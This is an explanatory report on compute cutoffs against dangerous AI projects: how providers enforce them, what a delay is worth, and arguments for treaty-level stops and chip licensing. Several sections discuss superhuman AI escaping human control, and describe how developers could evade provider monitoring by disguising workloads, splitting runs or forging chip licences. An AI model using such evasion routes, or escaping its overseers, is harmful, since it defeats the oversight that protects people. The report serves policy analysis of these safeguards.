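# Compute cutoffs that delay a dangerous AI project without stopping it: what the delay is worth

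## What a compute cutoff does, and how its value can be judged

A compute cutoff denies an AI developer the computing power, or *compute*, it needs to train or run AI models. A provider may refuse a new customer, suspend an existing one or withdraw access for good, either by its own choice or because a government orders it. Engineers measure compute in operations (often written FLOP) or in numbers of specialised chips.

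A compute cutoff is a last safeguard, used when a developer is close to building something dangerous and nothing else has made it stop. A developer with enough money can usually find other hardware, and in that case the cutoff delays the project by months and makes it more expensive but does not end it. People disagree about whether the delay is worth having. Some think it is, because it gives everyone else time to prepare. Others think a safeguard against catastrophe is worth little unless it is a *near-certain stop*, meaning a measure that almost always prevents the project from ever succeeding.

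### Why developers rent their chips

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Training one takes a data centre with tens of thousands of AI accelerators, chips that perform very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Heim, Fist and colleagues write in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that the chips had to be in the same place, at least with the technology of 2024. They estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report, would occupy around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days if the chips achieved 34% of their theoretical speed.

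In such estimates, the number of operations equals the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed actually used, times the running time. A developer with half the chips can therefore, in principle, do the same run in twice the time, which is the basic reason that losing hardware tends to cause delay.

Few firms can build clusters of this size. The upfront cost is large, and operators that buy power, land, cooling and network connections in bulk get them cheaper. Many developers therefore rent, either from the big cloud companies known as hyperscalers (such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) or from others with spare capacity. Renting is also faster. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love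 Anthropic* (2026). In May it rented the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, which SpaceX was to make available within the month. No developer could have built the equivalent in that time. The deal also made a leading developer dependent on a competitor, since SpaceX owns the AI laboratory xAI.

### What a provider can do to a customer

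Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers can act as intermediaries between governments and AI firms, much as banks do in policing money laundering, and they give the providers four roles.

As a *securer*, the provider protects models, data and trade secrets against theft and sabotage, using measures from locks and guards to firewalls. As a *record keeper*, it keeps information on who its large customers are and how much compute they use, most of which it already collects for billing. As a *verifier*, it checks whether customers are doing what they claim, for instance whether a workload is a large training run. As an *enforcer*, it restricts access for those who break the rules.

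A compute cutoff is the most severe enforcement measure, but a provider also has milder options. It can withhold compute above a set scale until the developer shows that it has notified the government. It can also slow a suspicious workload while someone investigates, shrink the customer's allocation, switch off one workload and leave the rest running, or impose a fine. The provider can do some of this without new law by writing safety conditions into its terms of service.

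A cutoff is technically easy when the target is an account. Providers control their own machines, and Heim and colleagues rate revoking a customer's access as highly feasible and already in wide use. An ordinary commercial case shows how blunt a cutoff can be. In May 2026 Google Cloud suspended Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software, during an automated sweep against abuse such as cryptocurrency mining. According to TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*, the suspension lasted nine minutes, but Railway needed around eight hours to restore its service fully because a control system on Google's cloud also governed workloads that ran elsewhere. Railway then set about removing its sole dependence on Google for that system, so a second suspension would probably have done less damage.

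### Where enforcement runs out

Cutting off a particular model is much harder than cutting off an account. A provider cannot tell which model a customer is training, or whether the model is behaving dangerously, without seeing the customer's code or data, and providers promise not to look. From outside, it can observe the number of chips in use, the power they draw and the traffic between them. In research settings, software trained on such signals has distinguished ten kinds of AI workload with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this accuracy would hold in commercial data centres, and note that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the consequence is a report to a regulator. A provider could therefore tell that a customer was running a very large workload, but would need another source to learn that it was dangerous.

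Customers can also hide what they are doing by disguising the pattern of their computations, which makes them somewhat less efficient, or by splitting a run among several providers so that none sees the whole. Heim and colleagues think splitting would be difficult at the frontier. If the next generation of models needs ten times the compute that triggers a report, a developer must find more than ten providers with enough capacity to stay below the trigger at each. But this difficulty applies to concealing a run, and a developer that one provider has openly dropped needs only one other host that is large enough and willing. The effect of a cutoff therefore depends heavily on whether providers act together.

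Ownership and geography also limit what a cutoff can achieve. When the developer and the provider are the same company or close partners, both profit from rapid progress and have reason to shield each other from the regulator. If one country imposes rules, customers may switch to providers in another, and Heim and colleagues warn that unilateral action would push high-risk projects in particular to places with less scrutiny.

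The study also found that US law, as of 2024, contained no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a frontier model that might be misused later, and that existing powers over foreign customers did not extend to domestic developers. Part of the law on foreign customers has since changed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an interim rule of 16 November 2026 on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres.

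Congress is debating shutdown powers over the developers themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. It covers only systems offered to third parties, so it seems to miss a model still in training. On 26 November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ended in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, comes closer to covering a dangerous training run. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what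 regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Both powers would apply to the developer, and a compute provider would be involved only if the developer disobeyed.

### Who gives up, and how long the others lose

The same cutoff can end one project and only slightly hinder another. A *marginal actor* is a developer that would give up or change its plans because of the added cost, delay or risk. A *determined actor* has the money and the will to look for other compute. These labels describe a developer's position in relation to a particular cutoff, not its general character. A well-funded company may be marginal if the dangerous project is a sideline, and a small group may be determined if the project is its only priority.

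A compute cutoff is unlikely to stop a determined actor completely. Other providers may accept the customer, knowingly or not, and a developer that owns a cluster can continue there, though more slowly. Nor does a training run have to restart from scratch, because developers save their progress at intervals and can load the saved copy onto other machines.

It follows that the length of the first interruption says little about what the cutoff achieved. The quantity that matters is the *net delay*: how much later the dangerous capability arrives once the actor has adapted. For a single training run, with the rest of the project unchanged, it can be written as

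net delay = G + W/r₂ − W/r₁

where G is the gap before work resumes, W the amount of computation still to do, r₁ the speed of the old cluster and r₂ the speed of the new one.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the net delay can differ from the length of the interruption. Suppose a developer loses its cluster on day 60 of a 90-day run and takes 45 days to find another, which is half as fast. The remaining 30 days of work now take 60, so the run ends on day 165, a net delay of 75 days. Now suppose the developer's researchers, who had no run to manage during the interruption, used the time to find methods that cut the remaining computation by a third. The run then ends on day 145, and the net delay falls to 55 days. Such gains are called *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning improvements in methods that let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. They work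 against every cutoff for as long as it lasts.

Net delay also covers only one project. If a rival reaches the same capability in the meantime, the world gains less time than the net delay, and possibly none.

### What has to be weighed

Four things decide what an incomplete cutoff is worth.

The most obvious effect of a compute cutoff is to gain time. The value of that time depends on what other people do with it, such as repairing vulnerable software, agreeing on rules, testing the system, or working out what is going on. An *adaptation buffer* is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, during which defences can be built. A cutoff may lengthen that buffer if it slows the developers behind the leader, but may only move it to a later date if it slows the leader.

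A cutoff can also lead a marginal actor to abandon a dangerous project, which in effect stops that project completely, even though the same cutoff would not have stopped a determined actor. The value of this deterrence depends on how many developers are marginal and whether they are the ones to worry about.

A cutoff also shows other developers what a provider or government will not allow, and it gives officials elsewhere evidence that someone with inside knowledge thought the danger was real. But developers may instead conclude that rented compute is unreliable and that they should own their chips.

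A cutoff can also reduce *visibility*, which is how much providers or governments can learn about who is using large amounts of compute and for what. A provider that expels a customer can no longer record that customer's use. The cutoff may also cause *displacement*, the move of a restricted activity to another provider, place or method. If the customer moves to a less cooperative host, nobody may be keeping records. This is a reason to prefer milder measures while there is still time for them, since a provider can still monitor a customer on a reduced allocation.

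These considerations cannot be added up in a common unit. The case for a near-certain stop also challenges the attempt to value a delay at all, because postponing a harm by some months changes very little if the harm is permanent and equally bad whenever it comes.

### The absence of a direct precedent

The best evidence would be a case in which a compute provider cut off a frontier training run because the run was dangerous. No such case has turned up in public reporting, but one may have happened, since contracts between developers and providers are largely private and both sides would have reasons to keep quiet.

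After the Colossus deal, Elon Musk claimed that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. This is the nearest thing to a precedent for a safety cutoff, though SpaceX is not known to have used the right, and Fortune (2026) noted that the formal press release didn't mention it. The ordinary terms of the lease would not work well for this purpose. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports that, under the terms in SpaceX's regulatory filing, either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, which is as long as the whole training run in Heim and colleagues' example. Musk has also given a commercial reason for wanting the machines back. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as saying that SpaceX might need them "if compute gets super tight", so it could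 be hard for outsiders to tell whether a withdrawal was for safety or for business.

Other events of the period only partly resemble a cutoff. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it suspended access for everyone until the department relented later that month (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The order kept people from using finished models but did not restrict the company's use of its chips. In August OpenAI paused some of its training runs over cybersecurity concerns (Deutscher, *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, 2026), but it did so voluntarily and could resume when it chose. In 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, over surveillance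 rather than a dangerous model.

The evidence on what a cutoff would achieve is therefore indirect, and each kind is limited in a different way. Theory and quantitative models can address the exact case, but their results depend on their assumptions. The restrictions on Chinese developers involve determined actors and frontier hardware, but they affect a whole country over years, whereas a cutoff would affect one firm overnight. Websites and companies that lost their providers show how quickly a customer can move, though few of them needed anything like 60,000 chips. Nuclear programmes have the longest record of being delayed without being stopped, but their materials are far easier to track than software.

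## What a few months of delay are worth

The time a cutoff gains is worth something only if people use it to reduce the harm. Otherwise the same danger arrives a few months later.

### What people can do with the time

Some measures against AI risk change which systems exist or who can use them. Others accept that a capability will spread and try to reduce the damage it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this second approach *adaptation*. A compute cutoff restricts capability, but it only delays the project, so much of its benefit has to come from the adaptation other people carry out in the meantime.

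Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or less worthwhile, *defence* keeps it from succeeding, and *remedy* limits the damage if it succeeds. Against an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, avoidance could mean international agreements to prosecute the attackers, defence could mean using AI to find and patch security flaws, and remedy could mean backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid.

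A software team can often patch a known flaw within weeks, and a grid operator could probably organise a drill within months, but treaties and new infrastructure usually take years. Before acting, society also has to identify the risk and choose a response, and Bernardi and colleagues note that action against smoking came decades after people understood the harm. A delay of a few months therefore helps most when defenders already know what to do.

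The policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why the time is limited in any case. The best models cost more to train each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She concludes that trying to keep terrorists away from a dangerous capability forever would be invasive and ineffective, and that governments should use the adaptation buffer to prepare.

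Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can delay when the capability becomes widely available, or forecasters can recognise the capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Earlier recognition matters for cutoffs aimed at the leading developer, which would otherwise only postpone the buffer. If defenders can already see what is coming, they can also prepare during the leader's delay, and a six-month delay would lengthen a two-year buffer by a quarter.

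She limits the argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. For that danger, the useful work during a delay would be mostly technical: getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. The results would also have to reach the developer that was cut off, which may not want them.

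### An illustrative model

A short formula shows how these considerations interact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in the example are invented.

remaining risk = p × (1 − m) × 2^(−d/h) × c

Here p is the risk of a catastrophe without a cutoff, m is the chance that the actor gives up, d is the net delay in months, and h is the number of months defences take to halve the risk. The last term, c, is the factor by which concealment raises the risk, for instance because the project has moved to a host that keeps no records. If concealment makes no difference, c is 1.

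Suppose the risk is 20%, the actor is certain to continue, the net delay is six months, defences halve the risk every twelve months, and concealment makes no difference. The delay then multiplies the risk by 2^(−6/12), or about 0.71, reducing it to about 14.1%. A measure that stopped the project outright 29% of the time, and otherwise had no effect, would reduce the risk equally. Each row below the example changes one of these assumptions.

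| Case | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| No cutoff | 20% |
| The example: six months' net delay | 14.1% |
| Net delay of one month | 18.9% |
| Defences halve the risk only every 24 months | 16.8% |
| Defences do not improve | 20% |
| The actor gives up 30% of the time | 9.9% |
| Concealment raises the risk by 41% | 20% |

A delay of any length is worth nothing if defences do not improve. Concealment cancels the gain when c reaches 2^(d/h), which is 1.41 for a delay of six months but only 1.06 for a delay of one month. A cutoff that delays the project by only a few weeks could therefore easily do harm if it leads the project to conceal its work. Concealment may also slow the defenders, because they would know less about what they are preparing for. If it doubled the halving time to 24 months, the risk would fall only to 16.8%, even if c stayed at 1.

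The formula leaves out a lot. It assumes that defences improve smoothly, but a repair that takes eight months may give no protection after six. It also assumes that the chance of giving up is unrelated to the danger, but the developers who give up may be the less dangerous ones. If another developer is two months behind the first in reaching the same capability, d should be no more than two, however long the first is delayed. A remaining risk of 14% may also still be intolerable, and that is the basis of the argument for a near-certain stop.

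### How much risk a month removes

h is the most uncertain term in the formula, because nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk of a catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) infers a figure from the judgments of the forecasting group behind the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. That document sets out four options for slowing American developers, starting with a temporary pause.

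Gan reports forecasts for an 18-month period that begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasters put the chance of an irreversible loss of control during this period at 75% if development proceeds at full speed. They think the chance would fall to about 40% if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

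Gan treats the safer case as a twelve-month pause at the start of the period, and asks how productive safety research would have to be to produce the lower risk. He sums the monthly hazard of catastrophe into a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A 75% chance corresponds to an H of 1.386, and a 40% chance to 0.511. To lower the risk from 75% to 40% in a year, each month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which halves the hazard about every eight months. With a halving time h of 8 months, the six-month delay in the example above would cut the risk from 20% to 11.9%.

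This figure depends on the 75% and the 40%, which are opinions, and on Gan's own assumption that the 40% case represents a twelve-month pause. He says his numbers are not estimates. He also cites much lower figures for the danger, including 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 from the Samotsvety forecasting group and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. In the illustrative formula, a lower starting risk would not change the proportional benefit of a month of delay, but less productive safety research would reduce it.

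The scenario is more useful for comparing ways of using a pause. Gan assumes that a laboratory normally puts half its compute into making models more capable and 5% into safety research. If safety research continues at its usual level during a twelve-month pause at the start, the chance of catastrophe falls to 40%, as above. If the laboratory moves all its capability compute into safety research, it learns about twice as fast, and the chance falls to 15%. Gan assumes that learning continues at half speed even with no compute for safety, since people can still study the models already in use. His formula then gives a chance of about 57%.

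A compute cutoff comes closest to the 57% case, because it also takes away the chips the developer would have used for safety research. If the developer keeps some chips of its own, it may well use them for the project it is trying to save. Outsiders would then have to do most of the useful work.

The value of a delay also depends on who gets the chips next. IFP, a US think tank, proposes moving resources from dangerous automated AI research to wider use of existing AI or to research on safety and resilience. A provider that cuts off a customer could do something similar by renting the machines to people working on defences. If it rents them to a competing developer instead, the cutoff may slow one dangerous project while speeding up another.

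A few months would not be enough to meet a strict safety standard in Gan's scenario. To keep the combined hazard from three frontier companies below about 5% a month, safety research would have to make the final model 57 times less hazardous than it would otherwise be. Even with all compute devoted to safety, that would take more than 17 months.

### What the delay costs

Delaying advanced AI also delays any large benefits it would bring. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers only the interests of people now alive, who he assumes have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the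 launch kills everyone, launching immediately raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it has little bearing on a delay of months. Bostrom's later models let the launch date vary while safety work gradually reduces the risk. When the initial risk is low, launching as soon as possible is usually best, though very rapid safety progress can justify waiting a couple of months. As the initial risk rises, the best delay gets longer, typically reaching a few years. The best delay is longest when safety progress is intermediate to slow, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress reduces the risk too little to make waiting worthwhile.

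The results also depend on how people value their future. If they care less about distant years, a longer wait is better, because the centuries they might gain count for less. But if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, caring less about distant years favours an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off also favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have less time to wait.

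Bostrom's premises can be applied to the six-month example. He counts 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 31 million in six months. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of them from the day it arrived, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. A six-month delay would then save lives on average if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. In the example, the delay lowers the chance by far more than that, from 20% to 14.1%. If the starting risk were 1%, the same proportional cut would lower it by only 0.3 points, and the delay would lead to more deaths on average than it prevented.

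Bostrom's choice of whose interests to count in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn strong objections. Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of the paper argued that counting living people's own years of life leaves out how much they care about whether their children flourish and humanity survives. Others pointed to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complex moral view and did not claim that this part was the right view overall. In a note to the paper, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. Giving weight to future generations would generally favour longer delays, because extinction would then mean losing far more than the lives of people now alive.

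Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers other than AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce other threats to humanity, such as those from synthetic biology. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined. In the example, delay raises the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 80% to about 86%. Other threats would have to carry a risk of about 7% over the same six months to cancel that gain, even if superintelligence would have removed them entirely.

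Customers also lose from a delay. Gan looks for policies that keep the monthly hazard and the total delay within fixed limits. If safety research is as productive as the forecasters' judgments imply, the cheapest policy of the type he studies is for the laboratory to do only safety research for seven and a half months and then resume development as before. Under this policy, customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. A cutoff that caused the same delay could cost them more, because it may interrupt existing services without warning.

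The harm could be much greater if the cutoff slows a careful developer and lets a reckless one overtake it. Suppose the leading project carries a 20% risk and is three months ahead of a rival that carries a 30% risk, and that whoever finishes first determines the outcome. If a cutoff delays the leader by six months, the rival finishes first, three months later than the leader would have. If defences halve the risk every twelve months, the rival's risk falls to about 25% in those three months, which is still higher than the leader's original 20%.

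A long enough lead would prevent this. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of the second, and that the second would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped altogether. On those figures, a country with a lead that long would probably still be ahead after a delay of a few months. A single company may have a much smaller lead over its domestic competitors.

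### Why the date matters

In Gan's scenario, a month of pause is worth most at the beginning of the 18 months. A pause removes the hazard of advancing to a stronger model, but not the hazard of running the existing one. Early on, the existing model is fairly safe, and whatever researchers learn during a pause reduces the risk in all the months that follow. Near the end, the existing model is dangerous and few months remain for that research to make safer. Pausing begins to raise the total risk 15.9 months in with the usual amount of safety research, or 14.8 months in with no compute for safety. Since three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, a cutoff used as a last safeguard might well come too late to help.

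In Gan's pause, the existing model keeps running, so stopping only the training run would leave people exposed to it for longer. A cutoff could avoid this problem if the provider also withdrew the machines that run the existing model. Both hazards would then disappear until the interruption ended or the developer found other hardware.

Bostrom, by contrast, sees advantages in pausing late, because researchers could then study the actual system. He expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months after the system exists, followed by about a year of fast progress and then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. The pause also gives developers time to test the system and hold it back longer if it keeps failing. But in his models most of the AI risk comes at launch,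 whereas Gan's existing model is dangerous whenever it runs. Whether a late pause helps depends largely on how safely the developer can contain a finished system.

Gan also tries a version in which stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. The best time to start a twelve-month pause then moves from the beginning to about the ninth month. But waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe only modestly, to 27% from 30% for a pause that starts immediately.

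The value of a delay measured in years depends on how near powerful AI is. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2026 that slowing the growth of capabilities could give safety work another year or two. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that if superintelligence is achievable, the United States should tighten its chip controls on China as far as it can enforce them. If the decisive period is only a few years away, a rival has little time to work around the restrictions, and even a short delay could affect who reaches superintelligence first.

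Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), which describes Sullivan and Feldman's argument, reaches the opposite conclusion for a world in which AI progress is slower. In that world, it argues, strict controls shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and let increasingly capable Chinese chips replace theirs. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* likewise expects that, as models spread, it will matter less whether adversaries can obtain compute and more whether defenders can secure the systems in use. The Brookings article, published in February, claimed that AI progress had plateaued. The rest of 2026 did not bear that out, but the article's argument about the effects of slow progress does not depend on it.

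Both sides are discussing controls that stay in force for years, which give the other country a lasting reason to build its own chips. A compute cutoff can instead stay in reserve until a dangerous capability is close. Waiting gives the developer less time to adapt and the defenders a clearer idea of what they are defending against, but waiting for certainty risks the late start that Gan warns about. Bostrom notes that acting too early is also risky, because if a pause comes before any danger is visible, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support another when it is needed.

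## The argument that only a near-certain stop matters

The examples above assumed that defences could halve the risk within a year or two. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think defences can't realistically improve that fast against the most serious danger, an AI far smarter than people that escapes human control. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit co-founded by Yudkowsky that now works on this danger. They want governments to prevent anyone from building such a system, for decades if necessary. A compute cutoff that a determined actor can get around falls far short of that.

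### One attempt, and decades of missing work

Yudkowsky set out the argument in an essay for TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little.

Yudkowsky expects that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail, fixing it and trying again, but here the first failure would leave nobody to try again, so the safety knowledge would have to be good enough before the first attempt. It took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He also said that nobody can calculate where the dangerous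 threshold lies, so a laboratory might cross it without noticing.

If he is right, a six-month delay provides about a sixtieth of the time needed, and the same catastrophe happens half a year later. Under the previous section's illustrative formula, if defences took 30 years to halve the risk, a six-month delay would lower a 20% risk only to 19.8%.

MIRI's governance researchers apply similar reasoning to the adaptation that Toner recommends. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will probably make some weapons cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against, with biological weapons as a possible example. Attackers could also have a temporary advantage in areas where defenders would eventually win, as they might in securing critical computer systems. The researchers think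 it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Adaptation would then be insufficient, though patching some weaknesses would still remove some of the risk.

Most of the disagreement is about the speed of safety work, and the figures on both sides are judgments. The forecasts that Gan used imply that research halves the hazard about every eight months, while Yudkowsky's estimate implies that it achieves almost nothing useful in that time.

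Yudkowsky has never quite claimed that a short delay is worth nothing. In the 2023 essay he called the six-month moratorium "an improvement on the margin". His later remarks sound more absolute. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* reports that he told the New York Times that anything other than an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", and concludes that his position leaves no middle ground. But that remark was about what would make his and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a success. The book's online supplement recommends some partial measures, including kill switches in AI chips and emergency shutdown procedures for large data centres. Its page *Can a technology really be stopped?* supports these as a cheap step that clearly would not solve the problem but might help in marginal cases.

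### The arithmetic of many projects

A measure that usually works can still fail if enough people try to get past it. Suppose it stops each project with 90% probability, and ten projects try independently. The chance that it stops all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 95% per project, that chance rises to about 60%, and raising it to 90% requires about 99% per project.

| Chance of stopping each project | All of 3 stopped | All of 10 stopped | All of 30 stopped |
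|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

Few organisations can afford a frontier training run today, so ten attempts may be too high an estimate for any one year. The number grows over a longer period, because developers try again and more efficient algorithms let smaller groups reach the same capability.

The assumption of independence matters a lot. AI developers depend on the same few chip makers, so a measure that works on one will often work on the others. If the ten projects always succeeded or failed together, a measure with a 90% chance of stopping each one would also have a 90% chance of stopping them all. Competition can have the opposite effect, for instance if the chips that one developer loses go to another.

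The calculation is also a weaker argument against imperfect measures than it seems. If at least one project would otherwise be certain to succeed, and any success would be fatal, a 90% measure raises humanity's chance of survival from zero to 35%. If each finished project carries only a 20% risk of catastrophe, the same measure lowers the total risk from about 89% to about 18%. The remaining danger is intolerable in both cases, but either result is much better than having no measure.

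A compute cutoff does worse on this test than the 90% measure because its value against determined actors comes from the delay, which the table does not include.

### What a near-certain stop would require

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that is the most detailed plan for getting close to a stop. They argue that the treaty has to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

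The treaty would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23. These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order was a hundred times the proposed 10^24 limit.

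To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A single hidden cluster of 16 H100s, running at a third of its theoretical speed, would need about six years to perform 10^24 operations, too long to be a useful way of breaking the ceiling, but it could perform 10^22 in about three weeks.

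The book's supplement suggests a stricter limit of about eight H100s. Its page *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* argues for a low limit because one that is too low hampers a few people's projects, while one that is too high could kill everyone.

Hardware limits would become less effective over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years, a training run at the treaty's ceiling would match what a run of 10^26 operations achieves today. Some inventions also bring several years' progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

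The treaty would therefore also ban research that advances frontier AI or makes cheating easier. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough that governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. Monitored training runs would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method, they would have evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

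If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters, and the others could still act against it after it left. Governments are not ready to accept any of this, so Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding the harder obligations in stages.

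Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict how well the plan would prevent a secret project by a member state or an open one by a country outside the treaty. Inspections can expose cheating, but they do not restrain a government that openly defies the treaty. For that case, the plan relies on export controls, sanctions and force. They note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

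A defector could also move quickly, because the treaty lets countries keep their chips to run existing AI. A government that seized its monitored clusters could immediately have the hardware for a large training run. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them would extend the *breakout time*, the time a defector needs to get that hardware, to perhaps a decade or more, but at a much higher cost. Leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project elsewhere and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

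Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that controls on training would no longer be enough once developers had a model that could largely automate AI research, because governments would then also have to control how people ran it. They do not estimate the probability that the treaty would hold, so it is unclear which row of the table the treaty belongs in.

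### A cutoff that reaches the developer's own chips

A provider's cutoff has no effect on hardware that the developer owns. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a system for temporarily halting all training above a set scale.

Under *offline licensing*, each chip would have a budget of operations. When the budget ran out, the chip would stop or slow down sharply until its owner obtained a new licence. An authority could cut off compute by refusing to issue one, wherever the chip was. The owner could load the licence from a physical device, so the method would work even on machines with no internet connection.

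Manufacturers could add a basic version to existing chips with a firmware update, which Al Ramiah and colleagues think would take less than a year to develop. A well-funded developer might tamper with that version or forge licences. A more secure version would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything the chip does, but developing it needs several years of research.

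Their other technical measures have gaps too. A developer could get around a cap on each chip's operations by splitting a large run into many small ones. Limits on the connections between chips are becoming less effective, because researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need. Locking a finished model so that it runs only on approved machines would hinder thieves but not prevent the original developer from misusing it.

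Al Ramiah and colleagues compare technical controls, chip tracking and legal powers to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. But they also recommend introducing the weaker kinds of licensing early to reduce near-term risk, which makes sense only if an incomplete system is worth something. Their answer to algorithmic progress is less demanding than MIRI's research ban. An expert panel would keep revising the compute threshold, and researchers could presumably go on finding ways to do more with less compute. Governments might accept this more readily than a ban, but it would make a long halt harder to maintain.

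### The same premise, with the opposite conclusion

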